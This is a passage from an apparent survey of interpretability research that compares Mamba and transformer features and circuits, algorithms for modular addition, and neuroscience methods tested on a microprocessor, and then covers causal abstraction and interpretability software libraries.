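Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report much stronger agreement, between Mamba-130M and the smaller Pythia-70M. They recorded whether each SAE entry was active on each of 10 million tokens from Wikipedia, and scored pairs by the Jaccard similarity:

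J = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

Nagaraj and colleagues call 99.98% of Mamba's entries "aligned" because their best match in Pythia scored above 0.35. But the highest score for any entry was 0.41, so even in the best pair, only one of the two entries was active on 59% of the tokens where at least one was. They set the threshold after seeing the scores and acknowledge that they had no baseline for what unrelated entries would score.

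That baseline could be high. Two unrelated entries that are each active on a share p of tokens will score about p/(2 − p), which is 0.38 if p is 55%. Entries in a sparse dictionary should be active far less often than that. But nearly all 12,285 "aligned" entries scored between 0.35 and 0.41, whereas correlations in the earlier study ranged from below 0.2 to above 0.95. It's hard to see why real features, some common and some rare, would all match equally well. Many entries may have been active on a large share of the tokens, which could explain the similar scores.

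The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 entries for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. This gave each Mamba entry more chances of a good match. It also undermines a second claim, that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated bits of formatting in one feature. In the example given, a Mamba entry responds to web addresses, hyphens and timestamps, while its Pythia match responds only to timestamps. A smaller dictionary could produce the same mixture regardless of architecture. Nagaraj and colleagues recognise both problems and present the second claim only as a hypothesis. Their study adds little to the evidence for universality.

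### Mamba's induction circuit

Networks with similar features may still have different circuits, so Wang and colleagues also looked for induction in Mamba. Given "lamp seven blue … lamp", a model that uses induction predicts "seven".

They used path patching on random sequences of this form and worked backwards from the prediction:

1. They replaced the recurrent state just before the second "lamp" with the state from a text where a different token had followed the first "lamp". In layer 17, this lowered the score for "seven" by 8 to 10 logits, whether the two "lamps" were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had little.
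2. They then patched what each token writes into the state of layer 17. Only the write at "blue" mattered, lowering the score by 9 to 17 logits.
3. Finally, they patched what the short convolution in that layer receives. Changing its input at either "lamp" or "seven" lowered the score by at least 8 logits.

When Mamba reaches "blue", its convolution gathers "lamp" and "seven", and its state carries the pair forward until "lamp" appears again. A transformer stores the same pair one token earlier, at "seven". Wang and colleagues call Mamba's delay "off-by-one" and also found it in indirect object identification, as did Ensign and Garriga-Alonso. They don't know why it happens, and nothing in Mamba's equations prevents it from storing the pair at "seven". Arora and colleagues later saw the same arrangement in small models trained on associative recall.

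Wang and colleagues conclude that the two architectures use the same induction algorithm. Their patching is good evidence for where Mamba stores the pair, but they didn't test how Mamba retrieves that pair from the state at the second "lamp". They also compared the two circuits only by inspection.

This result suggests that knowledge of one architecture can help researchers study another, but can also mislead them. The researchers knew to look for a stored pair because they knew how transformers do induction. But patching the write at "seven", where a transformer would store the pair, changed the score by at most 0.01, so a researcher who tested only that position could have concluded that Mamba has no induction circuit.

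### Different ways to add on a clock

Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter test, because researchers can work out nearly everything these networks do. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2.

Chughtai and colleagues studied a broader family of tasks that includes modular addition. In each, the network has to combine two elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations of a polygon or two ways of reordering five objects. They found that networks do this in three steps:

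1. Convert the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined operation.
3. Score each possible answer c by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c is the right answer.

For addition modulo n, the matrices are rotations, and the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), where k determines how far around the circle each step goes. Different values of k give different sets of matrices, and other groups also have several sets. A network can use any one set or add up the scores from several.

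The researchers trained simple feed-forward networks and transformers on seven groups, with four random seeds for each combination, and found this algorithm in all of them. In one feed-forward network, replacing the neurons' outputs with the matrix entries that the algorithm predicts reduced the error by 70%, which is strong evidence for the explanation. The algorithm fit less closely elsewhere. In transformers trained on addition modulo 118, keeping only the terms the algorithm uses raised the average loss from almost zero to 0.26, though random guessing would give about 4.8.

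The sets of matrices a network used depended on its random seed. Most of the 50 networks trained on reorderings of five objects used two sets, but some used more. Transformers consistently used fewer sets than feed-forward networks. Chughtai and colleagues take this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality. They still hope for a "periodic table" of possible features, from which each network would learn a selection.

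Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 59 can learn different algorithms. Some place the numbers around a circle and add their angles, which is the "Clock" algorithm. Others use the "Pizza" algorithm, which averages the two numbers' points and finds which slice of the circle the average falls in.

On a 12-hour clock, 1 + 3 and 7 + 9 both equal 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on this one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre itself, and so is the midpoint of 0 and 6, although the sums are 4 and 6. The scores for an answer c show the difference, with w =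 2πk/59:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a constant-attention network to one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, so it uses several circles to compensate for the inputs on which any one of them fails.

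The architecture influenced which algorithm a network learned. The Clock algorithm requires multiplying the two inputs, which attention can do, while the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute. The researchers varied how much of the learned attention each network could use and found that networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Models without attention won't necessarily use Pizza, though, since Mamba's gates also multiply.

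Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Zhong and colleagues left most of the others unexplained.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues instead that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. One group of neurons in a Pizza network responds at intervals of about 3.93, so it narrows the answer to roughly 15 evenly spaced candidates. Other groups use different intervals, and adding the groups' scores singles out one answer. The paper shows the same pattern in a Clock network.

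Both sides can be right because they describe the networks at different levels of abstraction. The more abstract description applies to more networks but allows fewer predictions about each. For example, someone who knew only that a network combines evenly spaced candidates could not predict that a single Pizza circle fails on opposite numbers while a single Clock circle does not.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found something similar in 2019, when they trained thousands of recurrent networks of several designs on tasks from neuroscience. The geometry of the networks' states varied a good deal with the design, but the arrangement of fixed points and the transitions between them were often the same. A measure that compares geometry, such as CKA, could therefore make these networks look different even when they worked in much the same way.

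### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even when their architectures, data and training objectives differ. Their explanation, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, is that all the networks approach a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, interpretability results should carry over more easily as models improve.

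Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that language models are similar mainly in how they represent a question, and much less in how they answer it. Their main comparison covers 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 800 questions on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They compared activations at the last token of each question, and split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity between models, measured by CKA, averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs of models.

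They infer that findings about how models process their input should carry over between architectures, while findings about reasoning circuits in late layers probably will not. The evidence for this is weak. The models are all transformers, so the study can't show what happens when recurrence replaces attention. Models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models in the same test, so the 0.875 for early layers isn't evidence that the models learned the same features. The low score for late layers is also hard to interpret, because deep layers had a CKA of 0.917 in another of the paper's analyses, and a low CKA can come from differences of scale, as in the example of language and sentiment.

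Other results count more directly against the Platonic hypothesis. Models were more alike on questions that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on questions that most answered correctly (0.830). One would expect the opposite if models became alike by representing reality correctly. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics allows fewer correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the variety of algorithms that tiny networks found for adding two numbers.

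The researchers also tested whether models share information about their own correctness. A probe trained on one model predicted another's successes with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the relevant directions changed only 1.5 to 5.5% of answers, so they concluded that the models hardly use this information. But Jiang's work on Mamba showed that the same information can survive in other directions, so the small effect of the deletion doesn't establish that the models hardly use it.

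The paper's general warning has better support. The paper cites a proof by Braun and colleagues (2025) that, in simple linear networks, how similar two networks' representations are can be completely independent of how similar their functions are.

### Testing for a shared algorithm

A researcher with a new model would like to know whether it works the same way as one already explained. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't require a description of either model's algorithm. They start from the idea that changing parts of a model outside the circuit for a task leaves its algorithm for that task intact. Researchers can make many such changes to produce variants of each model.

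The test then checks whether two variants of one model resemble each other more than they resemble a variant of the other model. It measures resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once from each model's side. If s counts how often the two variants of the same model are closer, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

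When variants of the same model are always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0. When they are closer only half the time, s is n and the score is 1, because the activations give no way to tell the two models apart.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers whose algorithms they had written by hand. The transformers checked whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also seems to reflect how closely two algorithms are related.

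Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on identifying indirect objects. Earlier circuit studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit and that Pythia models of all sizes use another. The test results matched this, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This difference is further evidence against strong universality, since both families are transformers that generate text one token at a time. It is less certain that the test detected the difference in algorithm, because GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data, which could make their activations differ even if their circuits were the same. Two pairs of models from different families also scored higher than expected, which Sun and Toneva could not explain.

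The method doesn't depend on attention, so researchers could try it on Pythia and Mamba. But making the variants requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so they would first have to find at least the outline of Mamba's circuit by other means.

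## Neuroscience methods tested on neural networks and a microprocessor

Sun and Toneva could check their test on hand-written transformers because they already knew which algorithm each one used. Neuroscientists can't check their methods this way on a brain, so Jonas and Kording (*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, 2017) tried several common neuroscience methods on a computer chip that engineers understand at every level. Many of the results resembled findings about real brains, but the methods explained little about how the chip works.

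### A games console as a laboratory animal

The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the silicon inside several of these chips and worked out how the 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, were connected. The resulting plan was accurate enough to simulate the chip running commercial games.

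Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated each game as a separate behaviour and each transistor switching on as the equivalent of a nerve cell firing. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play, so they recorded only the games starting up.

They judged each method by whether it led towards the chip's known design, which is a hierarchy. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and activates the parts that carry it out. Registers hold the numbers in use, and an arithmetic unit combines them. That unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders. Each one-bit adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

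### Wiring and lesions

In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording had already analysed part of the microprocessor's wiring. Their algorithm grouped the transistors around three registers by their positions and connections. One group contained transistors that store a bit. Two others were mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. A fourth controlled when the registers exchange data with the rest of the chip.

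These groups are real, and the first paper presents them as a success. The second calls the result "superficially impressive", because the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the groups don't reveal how the chip carries out an instruction. Both assessments are fair, because the algorithm recovered some of the parts in one small region but not the computation they perform together.

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game:

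| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, which makes no difference to the argument.

Disabling a transistor can stop one game and leave two others running, even if the transistor has a general function. A game is a list of instructions in memory, and no part of the chip is reserved for any particular game. Suppose a transistor carries a 1 into the highest bit of the adder. It matters only when a program adds numbers large enough to need that bit. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that does this before its first frame, disabling the transistor will stop only Donkey Kong. Calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be a mistake, because its function is still addition and a fourth game might need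 it too. A researcher could easily make the same mistake after disabling an attention head and finding that a model fails at one task out of three.

The kind of lesion also matters. A transistor stuck "on" can send false signals as well as fail to send true ones, so some of the 1,560 transistors that stopped every game may have done so by disrupting their neighbours.

### Five ways of analysing activity

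A tuning curve shows how strongly a neuron responds to different values of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to particular brightnesses, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. Their tuning probably reflects the stage of the game, since the code the chip runs and the picture on the screen both change from stage to stage.

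The second analysis measured correlations among 64 transistors during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a comparison with shuffled data showed that the transistors as a group were far from independent. Neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation. Neuroscientists often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact, but in the chip it arises from very simple interactions.

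Electrodes in the brain often pick up the combined activity of many cells, known as the local field potential. To imitate this, Jonas and Kording averaged transistor switching over small regions of the chip. Each region had its own rhythms, and power fell with frequency roughly as it does in brain recordings. Some neuroscientists take that pattern as a sign that the brain organises itself into a critical state, but it would be very hard to argue this about the chip, whose rhythms were by-products of its computation.

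They then used these regional averages to ask which regions influence which others. The method, Granger causality, compares two predictions of a signal Y. One uses only Y's own past, and the other adds the past of a second signal X:

Y_t = Σ_k a_k Y_(t−k) + Σ_k b_k X_(t−k) + error

X is said to "Granger-cause" Y if including X reduces the error in predicting Y. X may predict Y without causing it, by responding earlier to something that drives both. Jonas and Kording used a version that also accounts for the other recorded regions.

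The method correctly identified the instruction decoder's influence on the status bits (which record facts such as whether a result was zero) and the registers' influence on the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it falsely detected communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

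The last analysis used all 3,510 transistors. Non-negative matrix factorization looks for a few patterns that can be added together to rebuild the recorded activity:

X ≈ WH

The matrix X holds the activity, one of the two smaller matrices holds the patterns, and the other gives the strength of each pattern at each moment. No entry may be negative. Of the six patterns, one closely followed the chip's clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

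This method is the closest of the seven to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which also rebuilds activity from learned patterns. All three matches are correct, but knowing that a chip has a clock and reads memory explains little about what it computes. Jonas and Kording also compared each pattern with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, a reference that neuroscientists lack. Someone without that list might not have recognised the clock. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they displayed particularly clear matches.

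### Was the test fair?

Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain and urge caution about generalising. Neurons are analogue, a typical one has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and they evolved rather than being designed by a small team of engineers. However, some of the differences should have made the chip easier to study. It has one kind of component, no randomness and far fewer modules, and the researchers could record or alter any part of it. The differences also matter less for some methods than for others. Lesion studies rely on little more than the assumption that parts have functions, so it's hard to see why they should mislead on a chip but not on a brain.

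A better objection is that starting up three games exercises a narrow range of the chip's behaviour. Any part of the chip that start-up doesn't use will look unimportant. Jonas and Kording concede that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They kept to games because neuroscientists can't make a brain perform one operation at a time. That was reasonable for a neuroscience paper, but it means the study tested the methods together with a crude experiment. Interpretability researchers have more control and can write two prompts that differ by one name, as they did to find the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2.

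In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster describes the experiments he thinks would have worked. A researcher would vary the voltages on one transistor and watch its output, which would quickly show that it is a switch. Doing the same to a handful of transistors would reveal logic gates, and then larger circuits such as adders. Once the researcher understood each module, the wiring plan would show how the modules fit together.

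He holds up as an example to follow a study by Vladimirov and colleagues on young zebrafish, which swim to hold their position when the pattern beneath them moves. Destroying groups of neurons that were active during swimming had very mixed effects, and in one case the fish swam more often after losing an area thought to be important for swimming. The team learned more by stimulating small groups of neurons and watching which others responded.

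Benster's plan would probably succeed on the chip, where a researcher can set any wire and see the result. But the plan depends on finding modules, and he acknowledges that nobody knows whether the brain can be divided into them. The same doubt applies to language models, since one attention head often performs several unrelated functions.

Later papers have mostly cited the chip study to support an argument rather than reanalysing its recordings. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends that tinnitus researchers adopt the study's central idea of trying out methods on fully known systems. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) cites the study as a reason to define "reverse engineering" formally, and adds that a good summary of a circuit must preserve both the circuit's output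 and how the circuit computes it.

### Selective units and damaged networks

Tuning curves and lesions have close equivalents in artificial networks, so researchers can compare each unit's tuning with the effect of removing it. Tuning is a useful guide to function if removing the units that respond mainly to one class of image harms the network's performance.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers. They borrowed a measure of selectivity from neuroscience:

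selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 8 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. They then set one unit at a time to zero (ablation) and measured how much worse the network performed.

In a small network that reads handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no relationship with the damage caused by removing it (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or searching for the input that excites a unit most, may therefore be misleading.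 However, they tested selectivity for whole classes, and they point out that the result may not apply to features such as the curves and wheels that researchers have found in GoogLeNet.

Networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the true labels. So two networks with the same architecture can respond quite differently to the same damage.

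Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed with these measurements but looked at each class separately. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and has a unit that responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over 365 classes, those two losses come to only about 0.1 points, so they barely show in the overall figure. Across the network, removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger loss in the class it affected most. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made hardly any difference.

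Selectivity is therefore a poor guide to how much a unit matters overall, but a fairly good guide to whether some class depends on it. The bed unit also shows why it helps to combine lesioning with looking at the photographs that activate a unit. From a lesion study alone, someone might have called it a "youth hostel unit", repeating the Donkey Kong mistake, but the photographs show that it detects beds.

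Ablation can also understate the importance of a unit that has backups, like the name-movers in GPT-2. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing how selective the units became during training. They minimised

loss = classification error − α × (average selectivity)

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. In one network, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. In another, selectivity could be cut by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2% in accuracy. Even small increases in selectivity made every network tested perform significantly worse. The researchers also checked whether the selectivity had just moved into combinations of units, and found that it had mostly disappeared there too.

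This is good evidence that networks can classify images without class-selective units. It is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, which do develop such units and may rely on them even if other networks can do without them.

The results for language models are just as mixed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2019 study by Dalvi and colleagues, which found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones. In the same year, Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known neuron that tracks whether a product review is positive, and the effects were unclear. These findings might be compatible, since Dalvi and colleagues removed groups of units, while Donnelly and Roegiest removed a single unit whose loss others could have compensated for.

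### Lindsay's scale for judging a tool

Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes doing this kind of test systematically. The paper is a plan and reports no experiments of its own. It would apply many methods to many networks, and grade each attempt:

1. The analysis finds nothing, or nothing anyone can interpret.
2. It gives some intuition, but too vaguely to suggest an experiment.
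3. It suggests a specific experiment.
4. Someone runs that experiment, and the prediction comes true.

The paper's example is a network that recognises digits in noisy images. An analysis might separate its activity into components that vary with the digit and components that vary with the noise. If the separation is correct, removing the noise components should make the network more accurate. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every result, because otherwise only the successes will appear.

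By this standard, most of the chip analyses reached only the first or second grade. The lesion analysis reached the third, because calling a transistor specific to Donkey Kong implies that any fourth game would run without it. Jonas and Kording did not test this prediction, but they think it would fail.

Lindsay disagrees with them and prefers artificial networks to a chip for practising these methods. Artificial networks are more like brains, since their units also add up weighted inputs. Lindsay also counts it as an advantage that nobody knows how a trained network works. Researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, as the clock pattern in the chip illustrates. A method that uncovers an unexpected mechanism has also passed a harder test.

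But an experiment can seem to confirm a wrong explanation. Removing the noise components might improve accuracy for a reason other than the proposed one, and only testing the method on a system with a known design would expose the error. It makes sense to use both experiments and known systems, since each catches mistakes that the other can miss.

When researchers already knew how a system worked, the tools that gave correct answers mostly answered limited questions. On the chip, the wiring analysis found real groups of transistors, the matrix factorization found real control signals, and Granger causality got some connections right and others wrong. Sun and Toneva had more success with hand-written transformers. They used 100 versions of each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Their test could tell which networks shared an algorithm, but it did not have to identify the algorithms. Results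 for SAEs on artificial data have been mixed.

### Systems without gradients

SAEs and circuit methods are newer than the tools Jonas and Kording tried. No published experiment seems to have applied these newer methods to the 6502, an ensemble of decision trees or an ordinary program, but we can still infer what the methods would need from the design of these systems.

Gradients would be the first tool to stop being useful on an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree returns a number based on the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, and an ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. Suppose one tree adds 2 to a loan applicant's score if their income is above 30,000 and subtracts 1 otherwise, and another adds 1 if they are over 25. A 40-year-old who earns 35,000 scores 3. Changing the income slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. The same is true for almost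 every applicant, even though the score jumps by 3 when income passes 30,000.

Mixture-of-experts models have a milder form of this problem, since an edit can change their output smoothly as well as in jumps. A tree ensemble's output changes only in jumps, so methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of a patch would estimate every patch's effect as zero.

The simulated chip also operates on ones and zeros, and most programs contain branches and whole numbers, so they usually lack useful gradients. A program that only does smooth arithmetic may be an exception. For the others, researchers would have to try changes one at a time and measure the results, much as they swap tokens in a language model's prompt.

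### Linear features in registers and trees

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs recorded vectors but no gradients from the system it studies. An SAE could therefore be trained on Jonas and Kording's microprocessor recordings, using one vector per time step with one entry per transistor.

It is less clear whether the entries of the resulting dictionary would mean anything. The chip's registers hold numbers in binary, so a register containing 101 holds the number 5. A linear probe could read this as 4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1. But the number might be a score at one moment, a position on the screen at the next and part of a memory address after that. The meaning of a direction in the recordings would therefore depend on which instruction the chip was carrying out. A researcher could train separate dictionaries for different instructions, much as DLM-Scope used separate SAEs for masked and unmasked positions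 in diffusion models.

Some properties can't be read linearly from the bits. The standard example is whether two bits differ, because no weighted sum of the two is high for 01 and 10 but low for 00 and 11. If the chip computes that property, though, another wire will carry the result, and a probe with access to every wire would find it. Recording from only one register could lead researchers to conclude wrongly that the chip doesn't represent the property.

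A tree ensemble has no activations in the usual sense, but one can construct a substitute. Give every possible answer of every tree its own entry, and set the entry to 1 if the tree gave that answer. The loan applicant above gets the vector (1, 0, 1, 0), and the score is

(2 × 1) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 0) = 3

The output is therefore an exact linear function of this vector, just as a transformer's final vector is a sum of what its layers have added. An SAE trained on such vectors would find answers that tend to occur together, perhaps grouping applicants who are young and earn little. That grouping might come entirely from the applicants rather than from anything the trees had learned. One way to check, equivalent to Heap and colleagues' comparison with random transformers, would be to train a second ensemble on shuffled outcomes and see whether the same groupings appear.

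For an ordinary program, the vectors would be snapshots of its memory. These are harder to align than activations, because a program can store the same variable at a different address each time it runs. Researchers would need to match the snapshots by variable, which requires the source code, where the variables usually have names already.

### Interventions on a chip, a tree and a program

Interventions carry over most easily because all three systems have parts researchers can change and outputs they can measure. A simulator can set any wire on the chip, and a debugger can pause a program and alter a variable.

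Activation patching would also be a better experiment than the original lesions, which forced a transistor on. A researcher could run two short programs that are identical except that one adds 2 and 3 and the other adds 2 and 4. Copying the state of a few wires from one run into the other at the same step would show where the chip holds the second number. Both values occur in normal operation, so the patch is less likely than a lesion to disrupt the chip in unrelated ways.

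Timing would need care, because if the two programs took different branches, the same step would no longer correspond to the same operation. A similar problem arises when a patch changes the order in which a diffusion model fills in its words. The choice of wires also matters, because copying the chip's entire state would carry over everything it was doing and would be as uninformative as replacing the whole memory of a recurrent network.

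In a tree ensemble, patching would be exact but not very interesting. The trees don't pass information to one another when they make a prediction, so changing one tree's output changes the total by exactly the same amount, and there are no circuits between trees to discover. Large ensembles are hard to understand because they have so many trees, and circuit analysis offers little help with that.

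### Causal abstraction

What would it mean to have explained any of these systems? Causal abstraction is an answer that doesn't mention neurons, layers or gradients. It treats both the detailed system and the proposed explanation as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The explanation is correct if changing the system has the effect that the explanation predicts. In symbols,

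τ(L after i) = H after τ(i)

Here L is the detailed system, H is the simpler explanation and i is an intervention on L. The function τ translates L's states, and interventions on them, into the terms of H.

The one-bit adder in the chip makes a good example. A standard design adds three bits, a, b and c, in two stages:

p = a XOR b, g = a AND b

sum bit = p XOR c, carry = g OR (p AND c)

XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. One possible explanation is that the circuit first computes n = a + b and then adds c. The values p and g translate to n by the formula n = p + 2g, so p = 0 and g = 1 stand for n = 2.

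In one run, a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, which gives 1. In another, a and b are both 1, so p = 0 and g = 1. The explanation predicts that copying p and g from the second run into the first will give 2 + 1 = 3. It passes this test because the circuit then gives a sum bit of 1 and a carry of 1, which is 11 in binary, or 3.

The alternative explanation that p alone stores n fails this test. Copying p leaves the answer at 1, because p is 0 in both runs, but the answer would change to 3 if p alone stored n. The adder is small enough for a researcher to test every combination this way.

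The same reasoning refutes the idea of a "Donkey Kong transistor". If the transistor represented which game was running, copying its state from a Donkey Kong run into a Space Invaders run should push the chip towards running Donkey Kong. Anyone who knows the chip would expect this to fail, because the chip gets its instructions from memory. Lesioning the transistor can show that a game won't run without it, but doesn't test what the transistor represents.

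Sun and Toneva use causal abstraction to define circuits, representations and explanations of neural networks. Their framework doesn't depend on the kind of input, but all their examples are transformers. The adder shows that the definition makes sense for a chip, but not that anyone could use it to explain the whole 6502.

Researchers have to propose an explanation before they can test it. Jonas and Kording similarly say that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Researchers studying a language model rarely have such a good idea of what to look for, so they use SAEs and lists of top examples to suggest hypotheses.

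The translation τ can also carry out the computation itself if it is allowed to be arbitrarily complicated, and then almost any system will appear to follow almost any algorithm. Restricting τ to simple translations prevents this, but in a neural network "simple" usually means linear, which reintroduces the assumption about linear features.

Finally, an explanation that passes every test need not be the only one. Sun and Toneva cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who showed that several algorithms can fit one circuit and several circuits can fit one algorithm. Even the adder can be described either as adding a and b or as checking whether they differ and whether both are 1. If a researcher copies p and g together from one run into another, both descriptions predict the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish them. They can disagree only if someone forces p and g both to 1, a combination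 that never occurs in a working adder.

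## Software, trained dictionaries and the cost of a new architecture

Jonas and Kording could record and alter any transistor because someone had already built a simulator of the chip. Researchers need similar groundwork to study a new language model. They need code to access the model's activations, and they have to train new sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and retest what they learned from earlier models. A method that would in principle work on a new architecture may therefore be unusable there for months.

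### Rewriting a model or attaching to it

Most open models run on Transformers, a software library from Hugging Face. The library's names for the parts of a network differ from model to model. As Dumas (2025) notes in *nnterp*, the list of layers is at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama.

TransformerLens, one of the main interpretability libraries, used to reprogram each architecture as a version of one standard transformer, so code that recorded an attention pattern in GPT-2 also worked on Llama. Larson, the library's maintainer, describes the drawbacks in *TransformerLens 3.0* (2026). Each new architecture took a lot of programming, so support lagged behind the field, and any difference between the copy and the original could cause bugs. Small numerical differences matter more in mixture-of-experts models because they can make a router choose a different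 expert. According to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*, this made the errors in the output scores more variable than usual.

The library also simplified the weights. A transformer normalises the residual stream before a layer reads it, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. The scales can be folded into the layer's weight matrix W, because

(x̂ ⊙ γ) W = x̂ (diag(γ) W)

where x̂ is the normalised vector, γ holds the scales, and diag(γ) is a matrix with γ on its diagonal. The output stays the same, but researchers can then multiply weights across layers without keeping track of the scales.

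The nnsight library, introduced in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), takes the opposite approach. It leaves the original program unchanged and wraps each of its modules, the components that make up a network, so that researchers can read or replace any module's inputs and outputs. A new architecture needs no rewriting, but researchers have to find out what its parts are called. Dumas's library, nnterp, adds standard names on top of nnsight. It is designed for models in which every layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which a Mamba block lacks, and the models on its tested list are all transformers.

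Code that attaches to someone else's program can break when that program changes. Before version 4.54 of Transformers, Qwen and Llama layers returned a list of results with the activations first. From version 4.54, they returned the activations directly, so an experiment that still took the first item would get the activations for only the first text in a batch, with no error message. Dumas reports that the change caused such bugs in many experiments. When nnterp loads a model, it checks the shapes of the activations and whether interventions affect the output, and these checks caught the problem on the first day.

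Different models may also need different versions of the same library. According to the *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide* for the training toolkit LMMs Engine, the hybrid model Qwen3.5 requires Transformers 5.3.0 or later, while the diffusion models Dream and LLaDA require a version below 5.0. Anyone using the toolkit to compare Qwen3.5 with either diffusion model needs two installations of Transformers.

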